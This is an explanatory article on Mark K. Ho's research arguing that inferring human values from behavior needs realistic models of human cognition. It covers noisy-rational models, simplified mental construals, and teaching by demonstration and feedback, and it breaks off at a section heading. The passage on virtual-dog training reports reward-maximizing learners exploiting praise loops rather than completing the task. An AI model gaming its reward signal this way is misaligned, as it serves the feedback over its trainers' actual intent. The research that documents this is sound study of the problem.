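# Mark K. Ho's argument that value alignment needs realistic models of human cognition

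## The argument and the assumption it rejects

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals and values of the people it serves. One approach is to have the system infer those values from people's behavior, which requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Mark K. Ho, a cognitive scientist, has argued in a series of mostly co-written papers that the usual assumption is false and should be replaced with one based on research into how people think. Ho studied philosophy at Princeton, then earned a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in cognitive science at Brown, according to his *About Me* page. The Deep RL Course, where he has lectured, lists him as an assistant professor of psychology at New York University.

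### How a machine infers values from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and an algorithm searches for the behavior that collects the most reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write that function well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead tries to infer the reward function from observed behavior. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for doing this. The first is to build a machine that imitates an expert, and for this it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is what the expert had in mind. The second is value alignment, where it matters a great deal because the aim is to find out what the person wants.

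A reward function, unlike copied movements, also carries over to new situations. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which Ho co-wrote, gives the example of a person who avoids spinach at home. A machine that has inferred the dislike can predict that she will leave spinach on her plate in a restaurant, even though it has never seen her eat there.

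Rane and colleagues write the inference as an application of Bayes' rule. If R is a candidate reward function and ζ is the observed sequence of states and actions, then

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

Here P(R) is how plausible the candidate was before anyone observed the person, and P(ζ) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. P(ζ | R) is the probability that a person with those values would have behaved as observed. This term is a model of human behavior, and in standard IRL the designer supplies it in advance.

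The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. In a state s, the probability that a person takes action a is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward the person can expect from it now and later. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow values. With only two options the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the difference in value between them. With β = 1 and a value difference of 2, the person chooses the better option 88% of the time. Halve β and the figure drops to 73%; double it and it rises to 98%. At β = 0 she is tossing a coin.

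Suppose a machine watches a woman choose drinks in a cafeteria. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that she values tea 2 points above coffee or that she values coffee 2 points above tea. With β = 1, seeing her choose tea once raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 88%, and seeing her choose it three times in a row raises it to 99.8%.

The model is still the default. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, finds it throughout reinforcement learning, in IRL, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's comparisons of outputs. Pitis also shows that it is the only model that follows from a few axioms. The central axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two actions to stay the same regardless of which other actions are available. That condition fails when options are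 similar. If the woman is indifferent between tea and coffee, and the cafeteria adds a second, identical urn of coffee, the formula lowers her predicted chance of taking tea from a half to a third. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Ho has never published his case as a single argument. Put together from the papers, it runs as follows.

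1. Inferring values from behavior requires a model of how values produce behavior.
2. The noisy-rational model is wrong about people in systematic ways, not only at random.
3. Systematic errors in the model become systematic errors in the inferred values.
4. Cognitive science can supply a model that is both accurate and general.

Therefore value alignment needs models drawn from cognitive science.

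The first premise is close to a point of logic. A woman who chooses tea every morning may like tea and choose sensibly, or she may prefer coffee and choose badly every time. Her behavior fits both explanations, and only an assumption about how she chooses can separate them. Skalse and Abate accordingly treat a behavioral model as a requirement for every IRL algorithm. They list three common models, which assume respectively that people act optimally, that they are noisily rational, and that they pursue reward while keeping their actions as random as they can.

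The premise does not apply to every machine that learns from people. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), with Ho as senior author, observe that direct imitation works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble old ones. Stronger assumptions are needed when data are scarce or circumstances change. The premise also does not favor cognitive science over its rivals. The noisy-rational model is itself a model of how values produce behavior, so the case against it has to come from evidence about people.

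### Error with a direction

For any β above zero, the noisy-rational formula assigns the better of two options a probability above 50%. Noise can lower that probability toward 50% but never below it, so no value of β can produce a majority that reliably picks the worse option.

The Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, produces such a majority. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice, and judge whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If they were trying to answer correctly, lowering β would model them as less reliable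 but would not capture the direction of their error. Horter and colleagues make the same criticism of the usual practice of fixing one β for all human feedback, because it treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise.

Ho states the second premise most fully in a review article for engineers, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2022). Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, supervised Ho's postdoctoral work and is his most frequent co-author on these questions. They argue that a theory of human decisions should apply in whatever setting the engineer cares about and be accurate there. They say the field has mostly gained either generality or accuracy by sacrificing the other.

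Expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice, assigns a number to each outcome and has the agent take the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The theory is general, because predicting what such an agent will do in a new situation requires only those numbers and a description of the situation. Ho and Griffiths write that the only problem with assuming human rationality is that the assumption "turns out to be false". From the 1970s onward, Kahneman, Tversky and others documented many ways in which people violate the theory's axioms. The noisy-rational model has the same problem, because it is expected utility theory with some allowance for chance.

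That research produced a long list of heuristics (the shortcuts people take) and the biases that result. Each entry may be accurate for the situation in which psychologists found it, but several could apply in a new situation, and the list includes no rule for deciding which will dominate. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory partly formalized these findings by weighing losses differently from gains and replacing the true probability of each outcome with a distorted, subjective one. But it mainly describes how people choose among gambles, and someone crossing a road or cooking a meal is not obviously doing that.

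Banerjee and colleagues use this history to explain why engineers kept an assumption that everyone knew to be wrong. For a long time, only expected utility theory gave them both algorithms that scaled up and predictions that carried over to new tasks.

### From a wrong model to wrong values

The woman in the cafeteria might instead prefer coffee but take whatever is closest to the till, which is always the tea. After three mornings the machine assigns a 99.8% probability to her preferring tea, and after thirty the probability is even higher. More mornings would correct the mistake if her errors were random and β were set correctly, but they reinforce it when she has a steady bias that the model leaves out. This is what the third premise means, and Rane and colleagues likewise warn of systematic value misalignment in machines that ignore how people simplify their tasks.

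The damage depends on more than the size of the modeling error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that when actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. That person is contrived, with oddities placed exactly at the observed actions. They also proved a bound on the error under a smoothness condition, which is roughly that an action that becomes less appealing as a reward parameter rises does not become more appealing again as the parameter rises further. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most a constant times the average gap between real and assumed behavior.

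Hong and colleagues also tested ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate this play, then shifted the assumed model in steps from near-perfect piloting toward the imitation. As they did so, the error in the inferred reward, here the location of the landing pad, shrank. Ten players and one game are weak evidence about human values in general. Still, the experiment gives the third premise a more useful form than a claim about catastrophe would. The inferred reward improves as the model of the person improves, so better models are worth having even when they are imperfect.

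### What cognitive science offers instead

Ho and Griffiths sort the possible contributions into forward models, which predict behavior from beliefs and goals, and inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from behavior. Bayes' rule turns a forward model, the term P(ζ | R), into an inverse model, so a mistake in the forward model carries over to the inverse model.

People also have inverse models, which they use to infer one another's intentions. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Engineers can study it both to copy its design and to predict how people will interpret a machine's actions and respond, for instance by acting in ways meant to teach the machine. Expected utility theory describes how people interpret others much better than it describes how people behave. Experiments with adults, children and infants suggest that people interpret others as weighing goals against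 costs roughly as the theory prescribes. Ho and Griffiths leave for further research whether people also allow for others' limited powers of thought, though some early studies suggest that they do.

Their main candidate for the forward model is resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time, memory and attention. It builds on Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality in the 1950s and on later research in artificial intelligence. An agent that tried to compute every consequence of every action would never act. Resource rationality therefore defines the best decision procedure as the one that leads to the action with the highest expected utility, after subtracting a penalty for the computation used. Each step of thought counts as a mental action, and the agent stops thinking when the expected benefit of another step no longer justifies the extra computation.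 Choosing these steps is again a sequential decision problem, of a type that control engineers already know how to solve.

A study of snack choices illustrates the method. Eye tracking shows that people choosing among three snacks look longer at the ones they value more. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths assumed that each moment of looking gives a noisy reading of a snack's value, and worked out when another reading is worth taking. The best policy spends more time on the valuable snacks because those are the ones that matter to the decision. Other work uses the same method to explain why people give too much weight to extreme outcomes. Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding gets steadier but biased estimates by attending to the extremes.

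The hope is that one principle can replace the whole list of biases. Its generality would come from the optimization, which applies to any task, and its accuracy from accounting for the mental effort that thinking takes. But researchers must specify how much effort each kind of thinking takes, and if they can choose those values after seeing the data, they could make almost any behavior look efficient. The fourth premise therefore holds only to the extent that researchers can set the values in advance and use them to predict something new.

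Ho and Griffiths acknowledge that the work is unfinished. They describe engineers who ask for the latest ready-to-use model of human behavior and learn that "no such model exists". In their conclusion, they repeat that engineers have no unified model of human cognition and decision-making to draw on. Three years later, Banerjee and colleagues wrote more confidently that general theories of limited cognition had at last become available. But their own model covers only attention, and they leave other biases to future work. The fourth premise is best read as a forecast supported by some good early results.

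### A prerequisite or a help

Ho has published both a strong and a weaker version of the conclusion. The strong version is that value alignment cannot succeed without cognitive models. Rane and colleagues come closest to it. In their title, they call concept alignment, a match between how a machine and a person represent a situation, a prerequisite for value alignment. They also call inferring rewards directly from demonstrations insufficient for real systems that deal with real people. Their claim is still narrower than the general thesis, since it concerns one feature of human thought.

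The weak claim is that cognitive models help. Ho and Griffiths say only that cognitive science can provide tools that "may be useful" to engineers. Banerjee and colleagues go a little further, saying that systems that interact with people should take account of their biases and that standard IRL is "not guaranteed" to recover the behavior of someone with limited attention. IRL could still do well enough much of the time without that guarantee.

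The most quoted version of the strong claim comes from Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017). *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* states that a meaningful solution to value alignment must combine decision theory with "rich mathematical models of human cognition". Griffiths is among its ten authors, but Ho is not. The paper builds on Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which recast alignment as a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that does not. Despite the call for rich models, the person in the 2017 paper chooses by the noisy-rational formula, including β. The paper adds that she takes into account what the robot will learn from her.

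The four premises are enough for the weak claim, provided the fourth is at least partly true, but not for the strong one. Skalse and Abate point out that no behavioral model will ever be entirely free of error, except perhaps in narrow domains, so the strong claim needs a standard, short of perfection, for how accurate a model must be. It also needs a further premise, that a machine has no other adequate way to learn what people value. One possible alternative is to learn the quirks of human choice from a very large record of choices, without any theory of the mind behind them.

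## Inferring values from people who plan with a simplified picture of the task

Ho's most developed cognitive model describes what people leave out when they plan. Psychologists and AI researchers have long studied how planners limit their search through possible actions. A chess player, for instance, looks only a few moves ahead, or only at promising moves. Most of that research treats the planner's picture of the task as fixed. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed that people also simplify this picture and tailor it to the task. The paper, which *Nature* published in 2022, calls the simplified picture a construal.

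### Which details are worth keeping

A construal in this theory is a set of causes and effects that the planner takes into account. Someone dragging a coffee table across a living room may keep in mind that pulling the table moves it, but forget that the couch behind her is in the way. Her plan is flawless within that construal, and in the actual room she backs into the couch. The theory therefore has people plan inside the construal, but it scores the plan in the real task:

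VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is a construal, π_c is the best plan for someone who believes it, and U(π_c) is the total reward from following that plan in reality. C(c) is the effort of holding the construal in mind, which Ho and colleagues set at one unit per item. The result, VOR(c), is the value of representation, and choosing construals by this value is called value-guided construal.

Suppose that each step through a maze lowers a construal's value by 1, and so does each obstacle the construal includes. A walker who plans around a certain obstacle reaches the goal in 10 steps, while one who ignores it runs into it and needs 14. Including the obstacle gives −10 − 1 = −11, which is better than −14. A second obstacle is off to the side and doesn't affect the route. Including it as well would lower the value to −12, so the walker does better to leave it out.

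### What people remember of a maze

In the experiments, participants moved a blue dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal, around fixed walls and seven obstacles that changed with every maze. The whole maze was visible, so anyone unaware of an obstacle had not attended to it.

A maze with seven obstacles allows 128 construals. Ho and colleagues computed the best plan for each construal, scored it in the real maze, and assumed that people choose among construals with probability proportional to exp(10 × VOR(c)). To predict how aware people would be of an obstacle, they added up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. They preregistered these predictions, including the factor of 10. At least for this task, that answers the worry that resource-rational models can fit anything if researchers choose the mental costs after seeing the data.

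In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Obstacles that the model was more likely than not to include tended to have high average ratings. The result held for another 162 people who had to plan the whole route in advance, because the obstacles vanished from the screen after the first step.

To test whether people simply remember what they pass on the way, the researchers built four mazes with obstacles that mattered to the plan but lay far from the best path. Ho's lecture slides, *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, illustrate the idea with a driver who takes another road because a truck is blocking a distant bridge, though she never comes near the truck. After each maze, 78 people saw two locations and chose which one had held an obstacle. The model predicted both how often they were right and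 how confident they were.

Two control groups answered the same questions without planning anything. One group of 88 looked at the same patterns for as long as the planners had, and another group of 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a planner's path. The model still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers. In another experiment, people had to hover the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and the model predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

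The researchers also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including two search algorithms and various distances. On each of nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined analysis worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor. This is strong evidence that relevance to the plan guides attention, though other factors evidently do too.

Finding the best simplification by this method means solving the maze 128 times, which is far more work than solving the full maze once. Ho and colleagues therefore present the model as a standard for good simplification and leave open how people meet it. Ho suggests that a search through the possible simplifications could approximate the best one with little computation.

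### Where people fall short of the best construal

The formula applies the same penalty for any three obstacles, wherever they are, but in human vision their positions matter. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the ratings from the first two maze experiments and tested 35 more people in a laboratory, tracking their eye movements. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its two nearest neighbors too, and less aware of the obstacles farthest away. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the predictions of value-guided construal.

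They then added a spotlight of attention to the model. The revised model averages each obstacle's original probability of being included with the mean probability of its neighbors within three squares. An obstacle at 0.9 drops to 0.5 if its neighbors average 0.1. The revised model fitted the ratings better in all three data sets. In the new experiment, however, it improved the fit only for mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. The original model did better when the relevant obstacles lay mostly on one side.

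The spotlight matters for inferring values because it leads to systematic mistakes. People will tend to overlook an important detail that sits among unimportant ones, and a machine that assumes they use the best construal will infer that they saw it. The size of the effect varied considerably between people. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues were surprised to find that people solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original model. They suspect that features such as the maze's layout influence both awareness and speed. Whatever the explanation, closeness to the model's ideal is not a reliable sign of good performance.

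Habit is another source of error. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) studies functional fixedness, the tendency to overlook an unfamiliar use of a familiar thing. In the classic demonstration from the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf, but people kept seeing the box as a container.

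The 2023 paper reports two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults. Participants navigated mazes of large blocks, some of which had notches they could pass through. In the larger study, they solved twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. Ho wrote in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people ignored the notches while they were useless and kept ignoring them once they became shortcuts. According to Ho's slides, the type of training had a large effect in the test mazes (regression coefficient −1.90, standard error 0.17), and this effect weakened somewhat over the trials.

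The researchers compared people's moves with those of computer models. The best match was a model in which representing detail and switching from one construal to another both take mental effort. The effort of switching explains why people may keep using a sensible simplification after it stops being useful. Ho gives the example of a building in a pedestrian's way. Most people treat it as one solid obstacle, because people don't normally walk through buildings to get somewhere else, so they may never consider the public passage through the middle. A machine that observes someone walking around the building cannot infer from the current scene alone whether she dislikes the passage or has never thought of it. Knowing which buildings she is used to would help.

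### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Rane and colleagues turned the theory around to infer what a person wants. Standard IRL assumes that she plans with the true dynamics of the task, that is, with the real consequences of each action, written T. They replaced T with her construal of those consequences, T̃, and inferred it along with the reward function:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

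As before, R is a candidate reward function and ζ is the observed behavior. Each combination of values and construal gets a probability, and summing over the construals gives the probability of the values alone.

In one example, a woman named Alice wants coffee. She would much rather go to a local bakery than to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that people can enter only through another building. Alice does not realize that this building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food place.

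To show how much harm such an assumption can do, Rane and colleagues borrow a mathematical bound from earlier work on IRL. It limits the gap in performance, on the true task, between a learner that considers construals and one that does not:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

The discount rate γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. The mismatch, which runs from 0 to 2, is the largest difference between the real probabilities of an action's outcomes and the probabilities in the construal. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a mismatch of 0.5, the bound on the gap is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.5 = 45. But the discounted total of those rewards always lies between −10 and 10, so no gap can exceed 20. In a maze where a notch is open in reality and solid in the construal, the mismatch is 2 and the bound rises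 to 180. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, but at values like these it exceeds any possible gap. It gives no reason to expect a large gap in practice, so the case for modeling construals has to come from their simulation.

The simulation used three small mazes of blocks and notches, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The demonstrators were computer programs. Each preferred one of the goals and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, which made four kinds of demonstrator. The hard case was the demonstrator that preferred pink but did not understand notches. In two of the three mazes, the pink goal could be reached only through notches, so this demonstrator went to yellow twice and to pink once. Standard IRL inferred with confidence that it preferred yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred pink. Both methods did equally well when the demonstrators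 understood the notches.

This shows that the error can happen and that a machine can correct it if the right construal is on its list. Rane and colleagues wrote in the two possible construals by hand, and the simulated demonstrators followed them exactly. The researchers say that such a simple model would not be enough in real settings, where a person might overlook countless features.

They also showed the routes to 100 people and asked whether each traveler preferred pink and whether the traveler had realized the notches were open. In the hard case, 70% correctly said the traveler preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98% to 99% got the preference right. The two travelers who missed the notches took similar routes. Standard IRL favored yellow for both, but participants drew opposite conclusions about what the two travelers wanted. The 2024 conference version of the paper reports that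 this difference is statistically significant.

People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint model and at 0.757 with those of standard IRL. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, too few to distinguish the models, so nearly all the evidence comes from the hard case. Participants also read in the instructions that notches can be hard to see, and that people take their preferred goal whenever they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about what someone else has overlooked when they know to look for it, but not whether they do so unprompted.

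### How much ignorance should a machine assume?

The joint model needs a starting probability for each construal, and its results can depend heavily on those probabilities. The following calculation is an added illustration, not taken from Rane and colleagues' paper.

Suppose Alice makes three trips. On two, she can reach the bakery only through the unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food place. On the third, she can reach the bakery without going through the building, and she goes there. Let β be 1, let her favorite be worth 2 points more than the alternative, and assume the two possible preferences are equally likely at the start. A person who knows that both places are open then picks her favorite with probability 0.881.

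The standard model assumes that Alice knows about the building. If she prefers the bakery, her three choices have a probability of 0.119 × 0.119 × 0.881, or about 0.013. If she prefers fast food, their probability is 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.092. The model therefore puts the chance that she prefers fast food at 88%.

We now add a 30% chance that Alice does not know the building is open, in which case she always takes fast food on those two trips. For a bakery lover, the probability of the two fast-food trips rises from 0.014 to 0.7 × 0.014 + 0.3 = 0.31. For a fast-food lover, it rises only from 0.78 to 0.84. Once the third trip is included, the probability that Alice prefers the bakery is 73%. If the chance of ignorance is 5% instead, fast food is again the more likely preference, at 63%. The two preferences are equally likely when the chance of ignorance is about 9.5%.

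More data would improve the joint model's inference but make the standard model's worse. If Alice made twenty trips to the fast-food place while the courtyard was closed and one to the bakery while it was open, the standard model would assign a probability of nearly 100% to her preferring fast food. The joint model would assign 75% to her preferring the bakery, even if it started with only a 5% probability that she didn't know about the door. At β = 1, someone who knew about the door and preferred fast food would have gone to the bakery two or three times in twenty trips by chance, so twenty fast-food trips in a row suggest that Alice doesn't know. But that inference depends on having the right β, and a general proof shows that behavior alone cannot separate biases from values.

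Value-guided construal alone would not make Alice likely to be ignorant. If the bakery adds 2 points for her and keeping the building in mind subtracts 1, the best construal includes the building, and a bakery lover would find her way in. Explaining why she does not requires an addition to the model, such as a penalty for switching construals or a lack of information. Rane and colleagues mention people who do not apply for government support because they do not know they are eligible. These people never had the information, so they could not have judged it too much trouble to keep in mind.

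### Estimating what a driver ignores

A machine could set better starting probabilities if it knew a particular person's habits of attention. Banerjee and colleagues developed a way to estimate such habits from behavior, which they call attention-aware inverse planning. They add a bias term to the value of representation, so that a driver chooses a construal C in situation s with probability

P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

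In the first experiment, H is the sum of the weights on the objects in the construal. A positive weight on ice, for example, means the driver tends to notice ice even when it does not matter. A negative weight means she tends to ignore it, as someone used to driving in southern California might. The machine searches for the weights that make the observed driving most probable.

The researchers first tried this in a simple grid world. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the trip. Ice had no direct penalty but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights for ice, cones and parked cars, and gave the method 125 trips by each driver. It recovered the weights for ice and cones well but did poorly on parked cars, where a lapse would be most serious. The penalty for hitting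 a parked car is so large that most drivers attend to parked cars whatever their habits, so drivers with quite different weights behave alike.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether ordinary IRL could account for inattention by attributing unusual preferences to the driver. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, and gave IRL the true rewards plus an adjustable bonus for driving on ice, with a separate bonus for ice between cones. They also let it adjust the discount rate, the rate of random actions and β. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the driver fitted by IRL mostly crossed the first, drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. Overlooking ice differs from liking it because a driver who overlooks ice also fails to plan for the skid.

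The researchers chose this scenario to show that such a failure is possible, so it doesn't show how often IRL fails. The result also depends on the bonuses they allowed. A more flexible reward function could fit better by rewarding the driver for each observed move, but it would then predict her driving poorly on any other road.

For the last experiment, Banerjee and colleagues chose ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in which the driver had to merge, yield or change lanes. Computing a full plan for every construal would have taken too much computing power, so they used an already trained driving program and hid all but one of the other vehicles from it. They simulated 215 drivers, each with different weights for three cues about how other vehicles were placed and moving. The method recovered the weights reliably from 80 nine-second clips per driver, or about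 12 minutes of driving, but not from shorter recordings. Each estimate took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.

The other vehicles in these scenes followed the paths of real traffic, but the drivers under study were all programs that chose what to notice using the same formula the method assumes. Real drivers may not follow that formula, and they also shift their attention as a scene unfolds, whereas each simulated driver kept one construal throughout. The method was also given the reward function, so it estimates biases in people whose goals are already known, which is the reverse of the problem in value alignment. Banerjee and colleagues say that inferring rewards and attention together, and testing on human behavior, remain to be done. So far both groups have used simulated behavior. Rane and colleagues inferred unknown goals with two handwritten construals, and Banerjee and colleagues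 inferred habits of attention with known goals.

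## Inferring values from people who are trying to teach

Alice, on her way to get coffee, does not care what an observer concludes from her route, but a person who is teaching does care what the learner concludes. A cook making chicken for himself washes his hands when he has to. If he is teaching a beginner, he makes sure she sees him do it, so that she learns to keep raw meat away from the other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use this example to distinguish two kinds of behavior that IRL usually treats as one. When a person knows someone is learning from her, each of her actions changes the learner's beliefs as well as the world, and she may choose an action mainly for what it teaches. An algorithm that interprets such an action as simply pursuing a goal has the wrong model of her, even if she is thinking clearly and has overlooked nothing.

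### Showing and doing

The 2016 paper models a teacher who anticipates a literal learner, meaning one who assumes that she is simply pursuing her goal. If R is the reward function she wants to convey, she chooses the demonstration ζ with probability

P(ζ | R) ∝ L(R | ζ)^α

where L(R | ζ) is the probability that the literal learner will assign to R after seeing ζ. The exponent α sets how strongly she prefers informative demonstrations. At zero she picks one at random, and as α grows she settles on the most informative. The same formula covers teaching by example. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both consist of even numbers, but the second teaches "even numbers" better, since a beginner who sees the first will probably think of the number 2.

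In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the goals, the model favors a route that doesn't initially seem to lead somewhere else. People showing a partner the goal took that route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, where the model predicted no difference.

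In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of colored tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colors were safe. Half of the participants also knew that another person would watch their path and apply the lesson on a different grid, and that this person's points would count toward their own bonus. These participants visited a wider mix of colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and looped back to tiles they had already visited, on average 1.38 times compared with 0.10 times in the other group.

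The two groups won about the same number of points. One NIPS referee of *Showing versus doing* (2016) pointed out that a detour over safe tiles loses no points. The experiment therefore shows that people teach when they lose no points by doing so, but not how much they would give up to teach. Another referee asked whether the showing group might just have moved more randomly. The published paper addresses this by reporting that the teaching model fitted their paths better than an ordinary planner, even when the planner's randomness was adjusted to fit the data.

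Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm that doesn't account for teaching. It recovered the reward function more accurately from showing than from doing, whether the paths came from people or from the models. Ho and colleagues plot this gain but don't quantify it. Its direction matters for the wider argument because, in this case, inference improved when people departed from the assumed model.

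Two later papers replaced the choice among whole paths with step-by-step planning: Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, and Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*. The teacher now plans to change an observer's beliefs, and her payoff for each step is

r + κ × (b′ − b)

where r is the ordinary reward, b and b′ are the observer's probability for the true reward function before and after the step, and κ is how much she cares about informing him. With κ = 10, a step that raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth 3 points to her, so she would accept a loss of 2 points to take it. This version explains why people go back over the same tiles for emphasis. In the 2020 analysis, adding the observer's beliefs greatly improved the fit to people who were showing (p < 10⁻³⁹) but not to people who were doing (p = 0.15).

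The planning model also defines a pragmatic learner, who considers what the demonstrator meant to convey. To see whether people learn this way, the researchers showed the 464 recorded paths to new participants and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach. Watching someone who really was teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgment about a color by about 1.5, which would raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%. Being told that the demonstrator was teaching multiplied the odds by about 1.14, which would raise it from 80% to 82%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the teacher's behavior rather than the learner's interpretation of it.

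### Praise as a comment on behavior

People also teach with rewards and punishments, which an engineer might treat as the reward function itself. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether that works. Participants trained a virtual dog to follow a path around a garden and into a house, using feedback that ranged from a mild shock to a few treats.

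Suppose the owner praises each correct step. A dog that takes praise as a sign of what she wants will learn the route, but one that wants as much praise as possible will do better to walk partway, turn back and collect the same praise again. The researchers call this a positive reward cycle. An owner who thought of her feedback as an incentive would avoid creating one.

In the first study, people judged single steps by 24 different dogs. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one cycle with a positive total reward, even by their own judgment of what a dog would prefer. One such cycle took a dog through three of the four correct steps and then back to the start across the flowerbeds. With each response on a scale from −1 to 1, this cycle earned an average total of 1.20. The result held whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

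Fifteen participants gave rewards that roughly signaled correct actions, but another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. When people trained a single dog that kept performing perfectly, they also praised it less over time, and after seven perfect days the long loop no longer reliably yielded a net positive reward.

A stronger test used dogs that learned from feedback. In each of two studies, 180 people each trained a dog controlled by one of six algorithms. Two algorithms used feedback as evidence of the behavior the trainer wanted, and four were designed to maximize it. People could teach all six to stay on the path. They could teach the whole task to the two that used feedback as evidence, but generally failed with the maximizers, which kept earning praise on the path instead of entering the house. Simulated trainers taught all six the whole task by punishing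 wrong turns and rewarding only entry into the house, so the maximizers were able to learn it. The human trainers did not reduce their praise when a dog exploited it.

Ho also studied how people judge a learner's behavior against what it did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants trained a dog that had previously behaved badly, tolerably or well. In the last round, every dog took the same tolerable route, a detour that avoided the forbidden cells. Participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50, with negative scores for punishment and positive scores for praise. Their feedback on the dog's first step averaged 9.8 if it had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if tolerably and −10.8 if well.

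The researchers model such feedback as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, and V(s) is the value of the learner's usual behavior from that state. Suppose the forbidden shortcut is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 8. For a dog that always takes the shortcut, the detour has an advantage of 4 and deserves praise. Once the dog has mastered the best route, the detour's advantage is −2. The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after punishment, in proportion to the feedback. Researchers used it to train a small robot in five behaviors.

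The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet those dogs got the harshest feedback, perhaps because trainers expected progress. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also behave suboptimally even when the feedback is an advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

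Language allows people to state their wishes more directly. In *How to Talk So AI Will Learn* (2022), Theodore Sumers, Ho and colleagues distinguish instructions, such as "take the umbrella", from descriptions, such as "I hate getting wet". Instructions work better when the speaker can oversee what the machine does next, but descriptions work better when the machine must act alone in situations she has not foreseen, because they provide information about the reward function.

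### A game with one reward function and two players

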